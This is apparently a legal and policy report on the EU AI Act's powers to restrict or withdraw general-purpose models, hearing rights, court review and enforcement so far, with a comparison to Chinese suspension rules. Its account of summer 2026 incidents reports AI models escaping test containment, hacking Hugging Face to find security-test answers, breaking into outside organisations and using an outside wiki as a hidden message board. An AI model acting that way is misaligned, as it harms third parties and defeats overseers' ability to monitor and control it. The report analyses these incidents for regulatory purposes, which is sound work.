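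The best argument for the power comes from competition law. Before Regulation 1/2003, the law did not expressly let the Commission order interim measures, but in *Camera Care* (1980) the Court of Justice held that it could, because its power to end infringements would be ineffective if companies could do lasting damage during an investigation. This reasoning applies at least as well to AI models. Uuk supported Article 5(3), arguing that failures in a model can spread quickly to downstream companies and users, and that the precautionary principle calls for swift action against serious risks.

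Article 94 of the AI Act also offers some support. It gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the product-safety regulation, along with the exception that lets an authority act first and hear the company later in urgent cases. This suggests that the legislators expected the Commission to take urgent measures against models. But the exception only governs when the hearing takes place, and it would have a use even if it applied only to urgent requests under Article 93.

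The limits of *Camera Care* are also an argument against Article 5(3). The Court derived the interim power from a power to issue binding orders at the end of the case. In *Ford* (1984), it annulled an interim measure because the Commission could not have imposed it in a final decision. Under Article 93 the Commission can only request a withdrawal, so a binding interim order would go further than the final measure. The Commission could reply that a request backed by fines is binding in practice. That reply is reasonable, but it also weakens the argument that the Commission needs a separate power.

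On balance, CCIA Europe has the better argument, though not an overwhelming one. Few others have raised the point in public. The law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) and the trade publication PPC Land (2026) both mentioned interim measures without questioning their legal basis, though PPC Land stressed that the Commission could take a model off the market before any formal finding.

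A cautious Commission could avoid the problem by making an urgent request under Article 93 and using the exception in Article 94 to shorten or skip the hearing. The Act itself would be the legal basis for the request, and the Commission could fine a provider that refused. An interim order's main added benefits would be nominal speed and public pressure, but the provider would have a stronger argument against it in court.

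### The right to be heard before a withdrawal

Article 94 of the AI Act is the provider's main procedural protection against removal from the market. SpringLex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) reproduces the one-sentence provision in full. The provision applies Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020 to model providers "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary adjustments) and preserves any more specific rights in the AI Act.

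Article 18 covers any "measure, decision or order", according to the consolidated text published by the European Union (2024). The authority must state the exact grounds, inform the company without delay, and tell it how and by when it can challenge the decision. Before acting, the authority must give the company at least ten working days to be heard. If urgency makes this impossible, the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

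These rights almost certainly apply to a request for withdrawal under Article 93, and they should apply to an interim order too. CCIA Europe complained that Article 5(3) gave providers no right to be heard and asked the Commission to add the Article 18 rights to it. The Commission did not add them, but it didn't need to, because an implementing regulation cannot take away rights that the Act grants. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would harm them.

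The urgency exception matters more than the rule here, because the Commission can make an interim order only in urgent cases. But a case can be urgent enough for an order and still leave time for some kind of hearing. If a provider can switch off a hosted model within an hour, waiting two days to hear its side may do little harm. In competition law, the Commission must hear the company before ordering interim measures but may cut the time for a reply to one week. Article 18 has no such shortened period, though the Commission could offer one voluntarily. An order that followed even a brief hearing would be easier to defend in court.

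Article 18 also sets no deadline for the later hearing or the review. "As soon as possible" and "promptly" could mean days or weeks, and the model would be off the market in the meantime. Only the provider has the right to a hearing, so a company that built a product on the model, such as a hospital software firm, would have no right to be heard under Article 18 even if its product stopped working overnight.

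### The safeguards before a fine

Providers have more detailed rights when the Commission wants to fine them. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing to the preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft. CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The Commission may extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons before it expires, and it may ignore anything that arrives late.

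The reply can run to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or 235,000 characters in all, roughly the length of a short novel. Annexes that only contain evidence do not count. The limit will therefore seldom constrain providers, although CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to waive it for complex technical cases.

A more serious objection, from BSA, is that the provider can only reply in writing. In competition cases, companies can ask for an oral hearing, and an independent hearing officer deals with procedural disputes. BSA argued that written submissions may not be enough when a case turns on a model's architecture or training. The final regulation still provides for neither an oral hearing nor a hearing officer. This may also be a disadvantage for the Commission, because engineers who disagree about what a test proves can often settle the matter faster by questioning each other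 than by exchanging documents.

Once the provider has received the preliminary findings, it can ask to see the Commission's file. The provider itself gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential details removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see all the accessible documents without redactions, provided the Commission has their names in advance and they accept its terms. They may not pass on what they read, even to the provider.

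This arrangement protects other companies whose secrets are in the file, such as a rival that supplied test results for comparison, but it also prevents the people who know the model best from seeing some of the evidence about it. The outside advisers have one week to ask the Commission to release a non-confidential version of a particular document to the provider. Internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel stay closed to everyone, so a provider might never see the panel's discussion of the alert that started the case. The Commission can still use such material when necessary to prove an infringement.

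Uuk was concerned that a provider might use the file to identify and punish a customer that complained. Downstream companies often depend on the provider, which could cut off their access to its model or raise their prices. Uuk wanted the regulation to treat a complainant's identity as confidential by default. The final text has no specific rule on this, although its general protection for "other confidential information" may cover a complainant's name.

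The Commission has five years to impose a fine. This period can stretch to ten years, and it is suspended while the Commission's decision is before the EU courts. Once the decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the fine. No such limit applies to requests for withdrawal or interim orders, so the Commission could request the withdrawal of a model that had been on sale for a decade.

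| | Fine | Withdrawal request under Article 93 | Interim order under Article 5(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reply first | At least 21 days | At least 10 working days, unless too urgent | The same, but urgency will often rule it out |
| Hearing afterwards | Not needed | As soon as possible, if none took place before | As soon as possible, if none took place before |
| Access to the file under the regulation | Yes, after the preliminary findings | No | No |
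| Limitation period | Five years, extendable to ten | None | None |

A provider facing a withdrawal can rely on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone a right of access to their own file. But the regulation sets out a procedure for using that right only in fine proceedings, so providers have more detailed safeguards against fines than against withdrawal from the market.

### Review by the EU courts

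A provider has two months from being notified of an interim order to ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul it. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power, broke an essential procedural rule or misapplied the law, and it can appeal the court's decision to the Court of Justice on points of law. The period for challenging the implementing regulation directly ran out in October 2026, but a provider that challenges an order can still argue in the same case that Article 5(3), the rule behind it, is invalid.

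A provider's right to challenge an Article 93 request is less certain. The EU courts review only acts with binding legal effects, and a request may not appear to have them. But a provider that refuses risks a fine, so a court would probably accept the case. If it did not, the provider would have to refuse the request, wait to be fined and then challenge the fine.

The courts can change the amount of a fine, but if the Commission orders a withdrawal or an interim measure, they can only annul the order, not replace it with a milder one. They also tend to give the Commission some latitude on complex technical assessments, which would include most judgments about what a frontier model can do.

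Going to court does not suspend the decision. A company that contests a fine can usually provide a financial guarantee instead of paying, but a company that has to take a model off the market has no similar option. PPC Land reported that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had raised a related concern that the draft rules on access to models gave providers no way to contest the terms of access before they had to comply.

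The provider can ask the president of the General Court to suspend an order until the court has ruled. It must show that its case is at least arguable and that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The president then weighs the provider's interests against the public's. In very urgent cases, the president can suspend the order provisionally before the Commission has replied.

The doubts about Article 5(3) would help a provider show an arguable case. Irreparable harm would be harder to prove, because the EU courts generally treat lost revenue as harm that can be compensated later, unless it threatens the company's survival or permanently changes its market position. A start-up with most of its customers in Europe would therefore have a better chance than Google. Large providers might argue that customers who rebuild their products on a rival's model are unlikely to return.

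Even a provider that proves such harm can lose when the court weighs the interests. In 2023 the president of the General Court suspended Amazon's duty under the Digital Services Act to publish a database of its advertisements. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the suspension in March 2024. He accepted that Amazon had an arguable case and would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law without years of delay. The Commission would have a stronger public-interest argument than it had against Amazon if it had credible evidence that a model was helping people to attack hospitals.

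Companies that build on the model would find it even harder to challenge an order addressed to the provider in court. They would have to show that the order affects them directly and individually, a test that the EU courts apply strictly. Most could only ask to intervene in the provider's case, if the provider brought one.

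## How the EU has used its powers since August 2026

By early December 2026, the European Commission had not announced that it had restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model under the AI Act. The only formal power over models that it had visibly used was the mildest, requesting information under Article 91. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" to them (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). That reply does not cover other providers, and Article 93 does not require the Commission to publish a request for a measure. But customers would quickly notice if a frontier model disappeared from the EU market, and nobody appears to have reported such a disappearance.

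### The summer incidents

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August, shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed incidents it could investigate. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, had broken out of a sealed testing environment. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the models then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a security test. On 30 July, after reviewing more than 141,000 of its own test runs, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations.

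These incidents matter under the Act because providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks their models pose. If a model attacks outsiders during a test, its provider has probably misjudged either the model's abilities or the strength of the test environment. Reuters reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. The Commission could not yet compel them to answer.

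Speaking about the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, told The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The Commission may have been better informed than Parliament, since JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that both companies had told EU officials about their incidents.

### The August requests

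The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Each was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a simple request, but not for declining to answer. The AI Act makes no such distinction, and its Article 101 allows a fine for not answering. The Commission nonetheless seems to plan on two steps. If a provider ignores the first request, the Commission can send a second and fine the provider for ignoring that one, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August.

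Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv what the Commission had asked. On safety, it asked how providers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, including how they physically protect the buildings and machines that hold it. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what providers do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. On copyright, it wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

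News reports differ on who received which questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions, while more than 30 companies received the copyright ones. According to an October Reuters story, published by Dunya News as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), more than 30 companies received the safety questions and the copyright questions came later. Euractiv's version is probably right, because it comes from an interview with the commissioner in the week the requests went out and fits Mätzler's account that only providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their heavier duties under Article 55. The Reuters story also gives the maximum fine as 7% of turnover, but that is the Act's maximum for prohibited practices. The maximum for breaches of the rules on models is 3%.

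It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received requests in August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and the Commission described itself as in close contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic. But according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which would be an odd description of a group without OpenAI and Anthropic. The most likely explanation is that the two companies were handing over safety documents voluntarily in August and received formal safety questions only in October. The Commission has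 not confirmed this, though it has confirmed that it sent requests to Chinese companies.

### An incident report and talk of recalls

On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an outside website, DseWiki, as a message board. Cornelißen places the site in Graz, Austria, while The Star's headline, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), calls it German. Both countries are in the EU, so the Commission could no longer treat the problem as affecting only American companies. Within three days, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report.

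Article 55 required OpenAI to file the report "without undue delay", and the Commission did not need to use any power to get it. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a limit of five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. According to press reports that Cornelißen cites, OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company publicly confirmed the incident. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it on time. If it was late, the Commission would have a simpler case than one about risk assessment, because it would only need to compare dates.

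By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The testing does not seem to have been an evaluation under Article 92. Nobody has reported a formal decision ordering either company to give testers access to its models, and Anthropic had offered ENISA access to an earlier Mythos model months before the Commission could demand it.

The next day, a journalist asked Regnier whether the AI Act gave the Commission any means of dealing with such incidents. He replied that it could evaluate models and require providers to reduce risks, and that "in extreme cases and where necessary" it could restrict, withdraw or recall them. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly raised recalls in connection with specific incidents before. The remark had no legal effect, because a statement at a press briefing is not a step under Article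 93 and does not start any deadline. Article 93 contains the word "necessary" but not "extreme cases", which suggests that the Commission would treat removal from the market as a last resort even if the text does not require it to.

### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

On 9 October, the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting, called by the European Commission, to discuss losses of control, how far humans can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The legal step was again a request for information. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report, both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

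The questions were narrower than those in August. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked for every instance in which a model had breached containment, and asked whether the EU was affected and what the company had since changed in its risk assessment and its safety and security practices. The Rapporteur journalist Maximilian Henning found that the office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. His article, as summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, calls this a request for "additional" information, so there may have been a second round of requests in November, or the article may describe the October requests in more detail.

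The panel contributed some of the questions, which is less formal than issuing a "qualified alert". Neither the Commission nor the press has mentioned such an alert. The panel could still issue one, and the companies' answers might give it the evidence it would need.

If the companies' answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the models for compliance. The documents the companies provided voluntarily probably could not justify a compliance evaluation, because the office did not obtain them through a formal request. An evaluation of systemic risk would not depend on the answers.

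### The cases expected in December

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might slip to January. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers tests of unreleased models.

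Formal proceedings would lead towards a fine rather than removal from the market, and once the Commission opened them, it could no longer order interim measures. It would therefore have good reason to issue an urgent order first if it believed that a model on sale in the EU was about to cause serious harm. The Commission is reportedly preparing to open cases without such an order, which suggests that it sees the incidents mainly as past failures by the companies rather than an emergency on the EU market.

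### Staff and expertise

The AI Office is small for its workload. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, which reported Virkkunen's reply when asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce rules on advanced models. Since then, the office has had to review answers from more than 30 companies on copyright and from a smaller group on safety, while preparing two possible cases against companies with large legal departments.

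On 31 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was creating an enforcement team and expanding the AI Office. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and it can draw on ENISA and the scientific panel. The panel will take time to become useful. The Commission appointed its members in June, and when they met in person for the first time on 23 November, they were still deciding what to work on first.

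The office has also tried to rely less on what companies choose to disclose. Mätzler notes that it has opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for downstream providers. Whistleblowers could be particularly valuable for incidents like those of the summer, because outsiders can see few traces of escapes during internal tests.

JURIST reports that the larger team may question company staff and order changes, but those powers apply to AI systems, not to models. More staff will therefore speed up the analysis of evidence but will not strengthen the final step.

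### How the pace compares with the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the best guide to the pace of a new EU enforcement regime. The Commission directly enforces that act's rules for the largest platforms, as it does the AI Act's rules on models, and it began enforcing both by requesting information. Its first case under the Digital Services Act was against X, formerly Twitter.

| | Digital Services Act, largest platforms | AI Act, general-purpose models |
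|---|---|---|
| Enforcement possible from | 25 August 2023 | 2 August 2026 |
| First formal request for information | 12 October 2023, after 48 days | 24 August 2026, after 22 days |
| First formal proceedings | 18 December 2023, after 115 days | None by 4 December 2026, after 124 days |
| First fine | 5 December 2025, after more than 27 months | None |

The AI Office sent its first requests in less than half the time, and if it opens proceedings in December or January, it will be only one or two months behind the earlier pace. But the Commission took almost two years to go from opening its case against X to fining the company €120 million. At that rate, a case opened in December 2026 would end in late 2028, and models change much faster than that. GPT-5.6 Sol was part of the July incident, and by September ENISA was already testing its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A decision in 2028 could still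 punish OpenAI for poor risk assessment, but removing the model involved would achieve little by then.

The Digital Services Act has also produced one quick result, which is closer to what Article 93 is for. In April 2024, the Commission opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, and threatened an interim measure to suspend the rewards programme in the EU. TikTok suspended the programme two days later. It then committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that commitment binding in August, 105 days after the case began.

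A model provider could settle similarly, for instance by committing to switch off a dangerous feature. But the Commission would have less leverage than it had against TikTok, because the legal basis for interim measures against AI models is disputed. A rewards programme in one app is also easier to give up than a model that many customers have built into their products.

### Faster action or restraint

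Critics have pressed the Commission to move faster since before its powers took effect. In July, think tanks, members of the European Parliament and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter asking the AI Office to act as soon as concerns arise, and Uuk told The Next Web that companies should prevent harm, not just correct it afterwards. In November, the AI policy and safety organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to the EU's national leaders. They want the Commission to follow up its requests with every step the Act allows, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories, who include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the means to check these claims.

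The letter's stronger argument is the one about checking claims. The Commission has asked providers to describe their own incidents and safeguards, and it may be hard to spot an incomplete answer. The threat of a fine for misleading answers helps only if the Commission can tell when an answer is misleading. An evaluation under Article 92 would give it independent evidence, and the July incidents seem serious enough to justify one. The Commission has had the power to conduct these evaluations for four months but has not visibly used it.

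The main argument for restraint is legal. Lawyers cited by Constantin say the Act's research exemption covers testing, and the incidents that prompted the October requests happened during tests. Virkkunen counters in the Reuters interview that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle. If the Commission rushed into a first case and the EU courts rejected its view of the Act's scope, other providers could use the judgment to resist later requests. Avoiding that is worth spending a few months collecting facts, provided the companies do not use the time to delay.

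There is also a practical reason not to start with removal. The models attacked Hugging Face and the other organisations during their developers' own tests. If the Commission had taken the released models off the EU market, European customers would have lost access, but the companies could have continued the same tests. Removal would make more sense if the Commission found that a released model was likely to behave the same way when customers used it, which an evaluation could establish.

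## What Chinese law lets regulators suspend

Chinese regulators can suspend an AI service because of the content it produces, without first evaluating the model behind it. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, issued by the CAC and six other authorities in July 2023 and in effect since that August. The Measures are a departmental rule, so they rank below statutes and the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's central government. Partly for that reason, they contain few penalties of their own. Regulators must rely on statutes for the harshest steps, such as closing an app or revoking a business licence.

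### Which services the rules cover

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA's translation, applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A bank that gives its staff an AI assistant is therefore exempt, but it must follow the Measures if it offers the same assistant to customers on its website.

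The Measures are less clear about a company that only sells model access to other businesses. Article 22 counts anyone who supplies a generative AI service through an API as a provider, but Article 2 covers only services to the public. The business that runs the public product is plainly covered. Its supplier may be too, but could argue that it serves only companies.

The research exemption in the Interim Measures is much clearer than the one in the EU's AI Act. If a Chinese company's unreleased model broke out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, regulators could not use the Measures against the company for that. The Cybersecurity Law prohibits breaking into other people's networks. It punishes this with fines, confiscation of gains, short detention and bans on working in certain jobs, but not with suspension of a service.

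### Duties before and after launch

Article 17 covers services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase regulators interpret broadly enough to include most public chatbots. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces the filing requirement, which predates the Measures, to the CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and its 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", a term for AI-generated text, images, sound and video.

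The CAC has set up a separate filing procedure for generative AI and in practice expects public services to complete it before launch, although Article 17 does not state this requirement. The CAC's draft of April 2023 did, but the final text dropped the word "before" and refers to the 2022 rules, which give a provider ten working days after its service starts. Filing therefore works much like a licence. A provider that launches without filing is in breach, and a regulator can begin to move towards suspension without finding an unlawful answer.

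After launch, Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. Illegal content under Article 4 includes incitement to subversion or separatism, promotion of terrorism, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". The last category is vague enough to include instructions for a cyberattack or a weapon, so regulators could use the Measures against some dangers the EU treats as systemic risks. But they would be acting on content the service had produced for the public rather than on the model's capabilities.

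The draft gave providers three months to retrain a model after discovering unlawful output. The final version has no such deadline, which suits the technology better, because a provider can add a filter within hours but may need much longer to retrain and test a model. No provider can guarantee that a model will never produce prohibited text, but the duty under Article 14 begins only when the provider discovers such text, so one bad answer should not by itself be a breach.

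Regulators can inspect a service under Article 19, and the provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data. AGORA's copy has "models" instead of "scale", but Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), an English version of the regulator's web page that reads like a machine translation, correctly translates the Chinese word *guimo* as "scale". Providers must also explain how their algorithms work and give "necessary" technical and data support. Inspectors could probably use that phrase to demand tests, but the Measures do not mention model weights, which the European Commission can expressly demand.

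Article 20 deals separately with services from abroad. The CAC asks other bodies to take technical measures against them, which in practice means blocking.

### The trigger in Article 21

Under Article 21, regulators first apply the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress and other statutes and administrative regulations. Where these contain no relevant provision, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. In AGORA's translation, they must then order a suspension if "corrections are refused or the circumstances are serious". The Cyberspace Administration of China's version sets the same two conditions.

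Both translations give two alternative grounds for suspension, so a regulator can suspend a service without giving its provider time to correct anything if the circumstances are serious. The Measures do not define "serious". Both translations also make suspension mandatory once either ground exists, but the regulator still has plenty of discretion because it decides how serious a case is.

The translations punctuate Article 21 differently, which affects when a regulator can order a suspension. AGORA's copy puts a comma before the suspension clause, which limits it to cases that other laws don't cover. The other version uses a semicolon, as the Chinese text does, so the clause could also be read as independent. On that reading, a regulator could add a suspension even where a statute already makes a fine the only penalty for the conduct.

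The narrower reading is more convincing because the Administrative Penalty Law, the general statute on official punishments, lets a departmental rule fill in details only within the range of penalties that a statute sets. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) also treats suspension as a step for when existing law has no effective provision.

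PwC notes that the final text dropped two harsher measures from the draft, fines and termination of the service. A regulator that wants to end a service permanently therefore needs another legal basis. But Article 21 sets no maximum length for a suspension and no test for lifting it, so a suspension could last indefinitely. A suspension order applies only to "the related services", so the model itself can stay in use elsewhere.

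### Suspension, closure and loss of licence under other statutes

The Cybersecurity Law matters most for chatbots. 方's *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变* describes it as the main parent law for China's rules on online content, and notes that the latest amendment increased penalties for platforms that fail to police content or cooperate with regulators. The amended law has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to "network operators", which include anyone who provides a service over a network (CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026).

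Article 69 of that law punishes operators that fail to stop or delete prohibited information, in three stages:

- At first, regulators order the operator to correct the problem, warn and publicly criticise it, and may fine it 50,000 to 500,000 yuan.
- If it refuses, or the circumstances are serious, the fine rises to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan. Regulators may also suspend the business, close the website or app, or revoke permits or the operating licence.
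- If the consequences are exceptionally severe, the fine is 2 million to 10 million yuan, and regulators no longer have a choice about whether to add one of those further steps.

Even the highest fine is only about $1.5 million, so a large provider has far more to fear from closure.

Article 69 does not fit AI output perfectly, because one of the duties it enforces, in Article 49, concerns information that an operator's users publish, while a chatbot's answer comes from the provider's own system. Regulators can instead use Article 52 to order an operator to stop transmitting particular content, whoever produced it. If the provider does not comply, Article 69 applies. The law also allows suspension or closure when certain services, such as messaging, fail to check their users' real identities.

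Regulators have weaker powers over poor security. If a provider does not fix a known flaw in its product, or fails to protect its network, Articles 61 and 62 allow fines of up to 10 million yuan in the worst cases, but not suspension. A provider could therefore lose its app for failing to delete a banned political text but not, under this law, for leaving its model easy to steal. The amendment also added Article 20, which commits the state to better monitoring of AI risks and stronger security supervision but carries no penalty.

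The Data Security Law covers the handling of data, including training data. *China's New Data Law*, by Proteus-Cyber, reports that companies that mishandle "core state data" can lose their licences, be fined up to 10 million yuan or be ordered to stop operating. Regulators can impose similar penalties for serious leaks of data abroad. Article 45 also lets them suspend a business that seriously fails to protect more ordinary data, for example by leaking a large amount of it.

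The Personal Information Protection Law has the lowest threshold for suspension. Under Article 66, regulators can order an app that unlawfully processes personal information to suspend or end its service, even if the company has not refused to correct the violation. In serious cases, authorities at provincial level or above can fine the company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover, suspend its business and have its licences revoked. If a chatbot collected users' conversations unlawfully, this law would probably be a regulator's most powerful tool, although the breach would not concern the model's abilities. The Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, also named in Article 21, mainly deals with research misconduct and adds little power over a public service.

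| Law and breach | Suspension | Closure of site or app | Loss of licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, where other laws are silent | Yes | No | No |
| Cybersecurity Law, prohibited content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cybersecurity Law, poor security or unrepaired flaws | No | No | No |
| Data Security Law, serious breaches | Yes | Not named separately | Yes |
| Personal Information Protection Law, unlawful processing | Yes, from the first stage for apps | An app's service can be ended | Yes, in serious cases |

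Regulators do not have to use these powers in full. Article 73 of the amended Cybersecurity Law refers to the Administrative Penalty Law's rules on leniency. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, authorities can reduce or waive a penalty if the violation is minor or the company's first, or if the company has corrected it.

### Suspension because of risk

The 2023 rules on deep synthesis contain a power that is easier to use than Article 21 of the Interim Measures, because regulators don't need to show a violation. Under Article 21 of the deep synthesis rules, if the CAC or another authority finds that a service poses a relatively large information-security risk, it can require the company to suspend new content, new accounts or other services. The power also covers "technical supporters", which can include the company that supplies the model to someone else's app. The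 rules apply to generated text as well as images and video, so most chatbots are subject to both these rules and the Interim Measures.

Newer rules on human-like AI allow action on risk and carry heavier penalties. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual partners. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research without such interaction, so they mostly don't cover ordinary chatbots. If a general assistant added a companion mode, the rules would probably cover that feature.

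Regulators enforce these rules in stages under Article 30, which City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates into Japanese. As in the Interim Measures, they first look for penalties in other statutes and regulations. If those set none, they warn or criticise the provider, order a correction by a deadline, and may require it to suspend new registrations or other related services in the meantime. If the provider refuses, or the circumstances are serious, they order it to stop the service and may fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the breach harmed someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan.

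The 2026 rules bring back two sanctions that the drafters of the Interim Measures removed in 2023: a fine and an order to stop a service rather than suspend it. They also cover different breaches, forbidding providers to flatter users to the point of emotional dependence, manipulate them into unreasonable decisions, or offer minors a virtual partner or family member. Regulators could therefore stop a service for its effect on users even if each answer was lawful.

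Article 24 also requires the provider to restrict functions or suspend its service on its own initiative if it discovers a major safety risk. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the provider must assess safety and report to the provincial branch of the CAC at several points, including when it launches the service, adds a companion feature, or reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Provincial officials review these reports every year and can inspect the company's premises.

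App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing. If an app has broken the rules, they must refuse to list it, attach a warning, suspend it or remove it. A regulator can therefore cut off new downloads by approaching a few stores, even if the developer is slow to respond. Existing users of a hosted service would keep their access until the provider or regulator stopped the service.

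The new rules do not make clear which company should receive an order when one makes the model and another runs the companion app. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the rules' unclear definitions and call for separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

### Safety framework and general AI law

Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, dated September 2026, gives regulators no new power to suspend a service. The series began in September 2024 as guidance from a national standards committee on cybersecurity. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, only statutes, regulations and formal rules can create penalties, so regulators cannot punish a provider merely for departing from the framework. Officials could still use the framework to judge whether a provider's security assessment was good enough, and a poor assessment can lead to a penalty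 under the Interim Measures.

China has been planning a general AI law since June 2023, when the State Council put one on its legislative plan. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law that August. But in January 2026 the lawyers 贾 and 龙 wrote in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that China still had no statute devoted to AI, and Latham & Watkins' July account of the country's AI rules describes only regulations on particular uses. A general law could give regulators power over models as well as services. They now have power over models only where a rule, such as the one on deep synthesis, covers a model's supplier.

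### Notice and hearing

On paper, a provider facing a formal penalty has substantial rights. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, as revised in 2021, the authority must tell the provider what penalty it proposes and the facts and legal grounds for it. The provider can then make a statement and defend itself. The authority must consider the provider's arguments and may not increase the penalty because the provider objected. A decision made without these steps is unlawful unless the provider gave up its right to be heard.

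For heavier penalties, including orders to suspend business, close a site or revoke a permit, the company also has a statutory right to an oral hearing. It must request one within five working days, and the authority must give at least seven working days' notice of the date. The hearing is normally public, and the person presiding works for or is chosen by the authority but did not investigate the case. The authority must base its decision on the hearing record. The European Commission's rules on fining model providers do not include a right to an oral hearing.

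Suspension under Article 21 of the Interim Measures may not legally be a penalty. Where no statute or administrative regulation exists, the Administrative Penalty Law allows a departmental rule to create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. The law classes an order to suspend business as a heavier penalty, which such a rule cannot create on its own. If a suspension based on Article 21 alone is a penalty, the provider has a right to a hearing, but the rule seems to exceed the CAC's power. If it is a corrective order, meant to stop a breach rather than punish it, the rule is easier to defend, but the provider has no statutory right to a hearing.

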